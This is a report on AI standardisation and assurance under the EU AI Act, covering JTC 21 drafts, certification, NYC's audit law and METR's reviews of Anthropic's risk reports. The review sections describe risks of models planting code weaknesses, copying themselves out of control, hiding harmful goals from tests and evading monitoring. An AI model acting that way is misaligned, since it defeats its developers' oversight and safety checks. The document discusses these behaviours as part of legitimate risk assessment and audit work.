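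The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, which the EU could have adopted unchanged to save time. It ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what the management system is for. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the harm's severity. A company that expected few complaints about a discriminatory tool for ranking applicants could regard it as a small risk under the ISO definition, but under the AI Act it would have to start with the harm to the applicants.

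JTC 21 has worked separately from the international bodies in other cases too. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and the IEC. The European Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards and wants new standards only where existing ones don't match the law. Writing separate European standards takes longer, and companies that sell worldwide may have to follow two sets.

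The ISO/IEC 42119 series is closer to a test method. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, gives an overview of how to test AI systems and builds on established practice in software testing. Other parts cover red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find weaknesses, and systems that answer written prompts in writing. A technical specification has less standing than a full standard. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes such specifications as precursors that standards bodies use when significant uncertainty remains.

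Pouget and Zuhdi found the AI standards of early 2024 much vaguer than those in comparable industries. They cite an assessment of eight promising AI standards by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which rated all eight middling or poor for maturity and detail. One of their own examples is IEEE 7001, a 2021 transparency standard from an engineers' association. It defines five measurable levels of transparency for each audience, such as users or auditors, but does not link the levels to risk. A company can therefore use the standard to find out which level its product reaches, but not whether that level is high enough.

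An EU specification for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19 sets out the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople should carry out the test, the measurements to record and the thresholds for acceptance. No general AI standard is nearly as detailed.

### The remaining European drafts

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Apart from EN 18286, all of the requested standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to Marcelin. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality, lists these drafts among them:

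| Draft | Subject | What a provider could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Identifying and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Recording what a system did, so that others can trace a fault |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Telling customers how a system works and where it is unreliable |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Letting a person supervise a system and step in |
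| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | Evaluating systems that interpret images |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Protecting a system against attack |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Measuring and managing unequal treatment |

The computer vision and bias drafts matter most for testing because they deal with properties that a laboratory can measure. The vision draft could apply to software that analyses X-rays, and the bias draft to a tool that ranks job applicants. JTC 21 is also working on standards for conformity assessment, which assessors will need. A planned guide, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, will explain how the documents relate, but following it will not bring a presumption of conformity.

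All of these drafts are for high-risk AI systems. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models and instead pointed their developers to a voluntary code of practice. Therefore, no harmonised standard is in preparation for the model behind a general chatbot or for the medical advice the chatbot gives.

### Why AI standards are slow

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and writes about the committee's work, blames the delay on complexity, limited resources, the need for consensus and the novelty of the subject. Smith notes that the EU wants standards in areas that have no established state of the art. In those areas, JTC 21 cannot choose the best of several methods that already work, as a committee writing a standard for kettles might.

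Part of the difficulty is technical. Pouget and Zuhdi compare ordinary software to an engine, which engineers can take apart to check each component before checking the whole. Most machine-learning systems are more like the human body. Nobody designed their internal workings by hand, so developers depend on testing. Test methods also vary with the technology. A procedure for measuring errors in image recognition is of little use for a chatbot, and a committee that tries to cover both tends to produce general advice about governance.

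Value judgements are even harder. Most product safety standards deal with injuries, and a committee can rank a burn below a fatal shock without much argument. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and a committee has no comparable scale for ranking a breach of privacy against an unfair job rejection.

Pouget and Zuhdi report that members of CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for such risks because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority. ANEC and European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, agreed that these decisions belong in the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission could set the thresholds itself. For example, a consistent 20% difference between groups in job evaluation scores might trigger an investigation, while the threshold might be much lower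 for a system that controls access to medical care.

The AI Act lets the Commission set pass marks itself by writing "common specifications". The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any for the time being, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The standards bodies want public authorities to set the pass marks, but the Commission prefers to wait for the bodies to finish their standards. Until one of them sets limits for harms to people's rights, companies will choose their own.

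The work also depends on a limited number of people, many of whom have other jobs. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen. A large membership brings in more points of view but slows consensus. The Commission acknowledges that consumer groups and trade unions find it hard to contribute because of the cost and length of the process and a lack of standardisation skills.

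Standards in other fields have had similar delays. Smith cites the European cement standard, which has been under revision for over a decade. Cybersecurity rules for radio equipment had no harmonised standards until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive checks by a notified body instead of assessing their own products. AI is an extreme case of this problem, and the EU gave missing standards as one reason for postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

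### The October 2025 measures to speed up the work

CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure at a meeting on 14–16 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the new route for the most delayed documents:

1. A small group of experts who are already active in JTC 21 finishes six of the drafts.
2. The working groups that would normally write the text receive it for information and final comments.
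3. Each draft goes to public enquiry as usual.
4. If the enquiry is favourable, the standard can go to publication without a formal vote.
5. In that case, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

The first step addresses the main cause of delay, because drafting took up most of the 41 months for EN 18286. Skipping the vote saves much less time, perhaps a few months, and has a serious drawback. If someone finds a serious mistake during the enquiry, the standard may be published with it anyway, and the correction may have to wait for the second edition. In the meantime, if the Commission cites the standard, companies can rely on the faulty clause for a presumption of conformity. Without the vote, the Commission's own review is the last safeguard.

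CEN and CENELEC promised that the measures would make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. With about ten weeks of that quarter left, only EN 18286 had been published. The measures also added to arguments within the committee. Smith describes heated debates over working methods, participation and governance as members tried to meet the legal deadline without giving up technical quality or broad agreement.

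### The dispute over who writes the standards

A harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission cites it. The EU's Court of Justice established this in its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest requires access to such standards. But private organisations write them, largely in closed meetings.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argued that technology companies dominate the committees and are writing the rules for their own products. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations. It also asked for a better balance of interests and for consultants to name the clients they represent.

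The Commission replied that it had no list of affiliations to publish. The committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission also refused to treat working documents as law, since a draft has no legal effect. It said that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards.

The Commission addressed the question of industry dominance by citing a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. In the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This weakens the claim that industry has a majority but does not settle it, because the "independents" may include consultants whose clients are unknown, which was part of the complaint. Outsiders cannot check the survey without the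 experts' affiliations. Headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay an engineer to work on drafts every week while a charity sends someone to the occasional meeting.

Groups outside industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps pay for this. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average, and the trade union confederation €366,000, for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part.

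The Commission also argues that industry has to be at the centre because the work needs technical specialists and companies are the main users of the result. That is a good reason to include companies, and UL's committee for hair dryers includes manufacturers too, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the companies' names.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and its review of finished standards was meaningful, but she made several suggestions for greater openness. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced these suggestions two days later.

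Neither side got all it wanted. The suggestions do not bind the Commission, which has limited power over private standards bodies. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Court has ruled on access to approved standards but not on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

### Do early standards freeze bad methods?

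Some people would prefer to wait until the science of testing improves before setting standards. They worry that a committee working today would choose a poor method because nothing better exists. Companies would then build their procedures around it, assessors would train in it, and those who use it would gain legal advantages. When researchers found a better method, the companies and assessors would have a reason to resist the change, and the committee would need to reach another slow consensus to revise the standard.

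The record of other standards partly supports this objection. The cement industry has waited more than ten years for one revision. The international standard for safety-related software, IEC 61508-3, dates from 2010 and recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because engineers cannot verify AI in the same detail as ordinary software. That advice was cautious in 2010, but it does not help a manufacturer that already uses AI and wants to know how to test it.

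AI test questions also go out of date unusually fast. A standard that had required GSM8K as its mathematics test would now favour models trained on the questions.

The main argument against waiting is that, in the meantime, each company uses its own standard and can change the method whenever the results are disappointing. Under even a mediocre public method, OpenAI would have had to state how many questions its test for invented facts contained, and critics could have attacked the method openly. The radio equipment case suggests that waiting can also be expensive for smaller firms, because they have to pay someone to judge their products individually.

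The hair dryer standard shows that an imperfect early standard doesn't have to prevent a better one. UL's first requirement was incomplete, yet deaths fell, and UL corrected it within four years. But the committee could see from a count of deaths what the first version had missed. For many AI products nobody keeps a comparable count, so a bad standard could stay in use longer without anyone noticing its flaws.

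How serious the danger is depends on what a standard specifies. Rules about trials, settings, uncertainty and retesting will remain useful however much models improve, but a fixed list of test questions may be obsolete within a year. Committees could therefore standardise the rules now and leave the questions in a separate collection that testers renew and keep partly secret, as NIST does with its face recognition images. Where even the rules are uncertain, a technical specification lets testers try a method before anyone gives it legal force.

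EN 18286 largely avoids the objection because it prescribes no particular test and so cannot entrench a bad one. The objection applies more to the drafts on computer vision and bias, particularly if they go through the faster procedure. CEN and CENELEC have said that JTC 21 will start on the next versions immediately after publication, but their October 2025 announcement gives no date for finishing them.

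## Who checks AI systems, and who checks the checkers

A standard has little effect unless someone checks whether companies follow it. In the United States, an independent laboratory tests a hair dryer, and OSHA audits the laboratory. Several kinds of assessor check AI. Certification firms examine how companies manage AI, and accreditation bodies supervise many of these firms. Government institutes test some models before release. A few specialist groups, such as the nonprofit METR, assess the leading developers at the developers' invitation. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, no one accredited these specialist groups.

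### How an outside assessment runs

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company called this sabotage risk and judged it very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how an outsider can check such a judgement:

1. The assessor and the company settle the scope. METR examined the argument in Anthropic's report, which covered eight routes to catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control.
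2. The company provides access. METR received the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.
3. The assessor gathers its own evidence. METR used outside research and its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete, though it had not made those measurements for this review.
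4. The assessor reaches findings. METR graded the main claims on whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. It found several "significant" issues but no "critical" one, which would have undermined the main conclusion.
5. The company responds. An automated scan of Anthropic's training tasks had failed on 4% of them, for example, but Anthropic explained that people had reviewed those tasks. This helped persuade METR to downgrade one of its objections.
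6. The assessor publishes. METR also judged the five redactions, and thought that publishing those passages would have cost Anthropic something without telling the public much more about the risk.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but was uncertain about one of the main claims behind it, that the model could not hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might have recognised the tests as artificial. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an assessor working before release would not have.

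The private exchange in the fifth step can correct an assessor's mistakes and reveal the company's own, but readers can't check what the company said. For example, Anthropic told METR that one of its own experiments, which tested whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, used a flawed method and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

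Preparing material for an outside organisation can also reveal problems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents of unauthorised access, which it disclosed in July 2026. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

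### Present practice

Few outside assessments go into this much detail. Brundage and colleagues described the state of the field at the end of 2025 along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Usual practice |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers describe outside assessments unevenly, often without the methods and sometimes without the assessor's name |
| Access | Most assessors can only send prompts and read the answers, as customers can |
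| Rigour | Quality varies widely, and few companies or assessors publish a detailed account of the threats they tested for |
| Standardisation | Each assessment has its own confidential contract |
| Continuous monitoring | Assessments capture one moment, and companies then update their systems |
| Scope | Assessors mostly examine models, and seldom safeguards or how the company makes safety decisions |
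| Scale and independence | A few developers take part voluntarily, and assessors depend on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money |

Assessors' dependence on a company's goodwill probably makes the other problems harder to fix, because an assessor that insists on publishing its methods or seeing more of the company may not be invited back.

Some of this improved in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which widened the scope beyond products on sale to the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

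### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels do not measure how safe the company is, since a very thorough audit could conclude that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a limited set of internal documents | Most of what the company says, including that its documents match its practice |
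| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of a model's internal workings, training records, past incidents, safety documents and staff in several departments | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, and any process or decision the auditor asks about, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
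| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers, with short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Little beyond well-studied cryptography and the absence of entirely new ways to cheat |

The cost estimates are loose, but even the highest are small for a company that trains frontier models, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

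At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could not say whether the company had another system that could. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the tested model is the one customers receive. These checks can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but probably not a sustained attempt to deceive.

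The higher levels cover the whole company because a correct verdict on one product can leave out risks elsewhere in the company. A developer may run an unreleased model with wider permissions than its public chatbot. It may also protect the chatbot well while storing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, less securely. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

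AAL-3 is out of reach partly because auditors can't yet rule out a secret training run. To do so, they would need a reliable account of how the company had used its computing power, which is technically difficult to produce. The company would also have to give auditors access to its most valuable secrets without exposing them to theft. The software group OpenMined has tested a protected computing environment for such work with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small systems that weren't in commercial operation. AAL-3 also requires institutions that don't exist yet: several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the company, and an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports.

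At AAL-4, auditors would assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. They would inspect sites at short notice and take some computer hardware apart to look for tampering. These audits are modeled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think they might one day help verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. They guessed that AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon after January 2026. In the meantime, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

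METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has since reviewed several other Anthropic reports, and the terms of its reviews have changed.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

Anthropic published a second full risk report in August 2026. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long, and the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this rating with eight claims. According to these claims, the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

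*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by METR on October 20, describes METR's work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, because METR had agreed to the job before it received employee-like access. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering its conclusions.

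The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a model is safe only because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, developers need a new argument to show that a more capable successor is safe.

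Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers warned readers of this but could not show them the examples, so readers cannot judge how much weaker the monitoring was. In the review of Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, by contrast, the redacted passages had made little difference to METR's conclusions.

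METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI could greatly speed up research and development, including AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether it was important to the findings.

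METR (2026) reviewed the same topic in Anthropic's February report and criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey in which it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests.

In all of these 2026 reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the evidence or reasoning. An assessor too close to its client would be less likely to publish objections this blunt, but it might still produce the same pattern, so outsiders need some other way to tell whether METR is independent.

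### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Most companies that sell or use AI will never have an assessment like METR's. They are more likely to seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. An auditor first reads the company's policies and procedures, then visits to see whether staff follow them. If the company passes, the certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

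The certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working management system in the part of the company it covers, which could be one product line or one office. At the firm that ranks job applicants, the auditor would check that staff had followed the firm's own procedure for testing the tool, but would not run the tool on sample applications.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received such a certificate from Schellman, an American certification firm. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A good management system should make such a gap easier to find and correct, but certification does not involve testing the filter.

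A certificate's reliability also depends on the firm that issues it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general requirements for firms that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems, such as what their auditors must know about AI. Without that knowledge, an auditor experienced in factory quality systems might miss an obvious question about training data. Firms could issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for about 19 months before these additional requirements existed.

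Accreditation bodies check the certifiers partly by watching them conduct real audits. In September 2025 UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, was doing this in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers, including Schellman and the British standards body BSI, were close to finishing the accreditation process, and another 12 had applied. UKAS presented this work as support for the British government's plan to build a profession of AI assurance.

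Accreditation makes a certification scheme more credible but can slow its response to new technology, Gazula observes in *Demystifying the AI Assurance Landscape*. Gazula also warns that narrow certificates may give companies a false sense of security. The article comes from the Responsible AI Institute, which offers assessments and certifications and so has an interest in the broader reviews the article recommends. But *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, reaches a similar view of the technology, finding some assurance methods usable for narrow AI applications and company processes, while those for systems based on large language models are "in their infancy".

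### How checking has failed elsewhere

Accreditation and formal independence did not prevent some of the worst failures in older industries. In aviation, the weak point was that the FAA delegated checks to manufacturers' own employees. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. It later made the software more powerful, and FAA officials never fully understood the final version. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020, a US House committee investigating the plane cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

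AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate checks to developers, because a developer knows its model better than any official does. Delegation can work if the regulator keeps enough in-house experts to recognise which questions it should not delegate.

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, depended on the company for money. It earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, including about $27 million for consulting and other work besides the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts in outside partnerships, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following year Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and put a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, in charge of hiring the auditor.

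Wirecard's auditor, EY, relied too much on the client and its associates for evidence. EY approved the company's accounts for about a decade, but in June 2020 it emerged that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money. An AI auditor at AAL-1 is in a similar position when it accepts what a developer says about its own training runs.

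The closest parallel to management-system certification is the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit beforehand. By the time French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

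A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the manufacturer was using the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules. An assessor that doesn't make these checks may not find such evidence. The EU has since required notified bodies to make surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years.

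### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, employers may use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

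In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that their tool did not "substantially assist" anyone because a recruiter made the final choice. The law leaves that judgement to employers, and outsiders cannot see how they made it.

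Nearly all the published audits reported selection ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected the less favoured group more than 80% as often as the most favoured one. American discrimination cases commonly use 0.8 as a rule of thumb. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, since publishing the figures could invite a lawsuit.

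The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department enforcing the rules on hiring tools relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When they tested the city's telephone hotline, it misrouted three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools.

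Few people are likely to complain if employers don't tell candidates about the tool, as the law requires. The law also has no accreditation scheme for auditors. It requires them to be independent of the employer and the tool's maker, but nobody routinely checks their work.

### Remedies for dependent checkers

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This nonprofit body would write standards for the government to approve, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be most useful in a case like Wirecard, where an inspector reading the audit files could have noticed that a basic check was missing. Germany's audit regulator fined Wirecard's auditor, EY, €500,000 and banned it from taking certain new clients for two years, but only in 2023. To prevent such failures, the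 new body would have to inspect audits routinely.

People disagree about whether AI auditing is mature enough for this. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, thinks outside groups should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and a company would gain less by choosing a friendly evaluator.

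Publication would make the checkers easier to check without any new institution. But it works badly when the crucial evidence is secret, as with the examples that Jurkovic and colleagues could describe only in general terms. An official body with access to the unredacted material would help in those cases. It could start by setting rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and the disclosure of methods, and wait until the science improves before choosing tests.

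Limits on payment would address the problem seen at Enron. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, avoid depending on one client for their income, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. However, Accenture, one of its evaluators, announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. There is no evidence that the partnership has affected Accenture's assessments, but after Enron, Congress restricted auditors from doing other business with their clients because such ties could compromise their audits.

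Evaluators can depend on AI companies through social ties as well as money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. These ties will be hard to avoid while so few people understand frontier models, but METR could keep staff with close ties to a company off that company's reviews.

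Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The terms have improved since that essay appeared in September 2026. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported in October that six METR staff had received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. These changes were quick and needed no new institution, so they are the easiest remedy for other developers to copy. But Anthropic made them voluntarily and could reverse them.

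Contracts could offer some protection against that. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as a financial auditor qualifies its opinion when it cannot obtain the evidence it needs. They also want legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Neither measure would help if a developer declined to hire an auditor, so some American proposals would legally require outside testing of frontier models. Experience with Local Law 144 suggests that such a law should define precisely which companies it covers and fund an agency to look for those that do not comply.

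## The European Union: legal duties waiting for standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers far more than New York City's hiring law, from exam-marking software to frontier models. It lets officials fine companies and take AI systems off the market. But its main testing duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, largely because the standards meant to explain how to meet them were late.

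### How the Act uses product law

The Act works much like the Low Voltage Directive. The law sets broad requirements, harmonised standards supply the detail, and the provider affixes the CE marking once its product has passed a conformity assessment. The requirements for "high-risk" systems cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, information for customers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure.

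An AI system can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act for two reasons. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under certain EU product laws, as X-ray software does. A hair dryer with AI temperature control would not normally qualify, since the Low Voltage Directive, which covers it, never requires an outside check. The second is that the system serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, which cover eight areas including employment, education, policing and border control.

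| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, exam-marking, credit-scoring and most other listed uses | The provider alone |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The provider alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body, which checks the AI requirements at the same time |
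| AI in machinery, cars and aircraft | Whoever the rules for that sector require, once those rules include equivalent AI requirements |

The recruitment firm from the earlier example will therefore assess its own ranking tool:

1. It confirms that its quality-management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares the tool's technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems.
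3. It checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

Nobody outside the firm has to examine the tool or its test results before it goes on sale.

A provider can also conclude that a system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk, perhaps because it only converts CVs into a standard format. New York City left a similar judgement to employers, but the EU requires the provider to document its assessment and register the system. The Omnibus removed the short summary of the provider's reasons from the registration, so the public will learn less. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The ranking tool could not use this exemption because it profiles individuals.

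Missing standards affect each group differently. Without them, a company selling emotion-recognition software cannot assess its own product and must use a notified body. Some product laws also let manufacturers skip the outside check if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Late standards therefore create more work for notified bodies in these two cases. The recruitment firm assesses its own product either way, but has less guidance on how to do it.

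### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have applied. It delayed those duties by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The recitals' two main reasons are that the standards and other guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessors the Act relies on. Enforcing the original dates would have made compliance much more expensive. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, describes other changes intended to reduce costs, such as simplified documentation for companies that have fewer than 750 employees and fall within financial limits.

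These reasons are strongest for makers of biometric systems and regulated products, who might have had to pay for a check that few assessors were ready to carry out. They are weaker for the recruitment firm, which would have assessed itself anyway. It could have registered its tool, kept records and reported serious incidents without waiting for a standard on bias.

Politics probably played a part too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises a *New York Times* article based on more than 20 interviews. The article reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

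The delay will also have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit on the market by then is enough to exempt the whole model. If the recruitment firm sells its tool to a single employer in November 2027, it can sell the same version to hundreds more in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers' tools have no such deadline.

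The exemption gives companies a reason to release products early and then not change them. Most AI companies will want to update their software, so the exemption may not last long in practice, depending on which updates authorities treat as significant. Under a lenient reading, a tool could stay exempt after changes that would have voided a hair dryer's approval, but a strict reading would bring most tools under the Act within a year or two.

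The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if standards are late again. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must have supporting measures ready in time, but its deadline for guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties apply.

### National authorities and notified bodies

Each member state must have a notifying authority, which designates and supervises notified bodies, and at least one market surveillance authority, which deals with products on sale. The deadline for appointing them was 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 member states had both. Another 12, including Germany and France, had made partial progress, such as a draft law or one of the two authorities, and the other six had neither.

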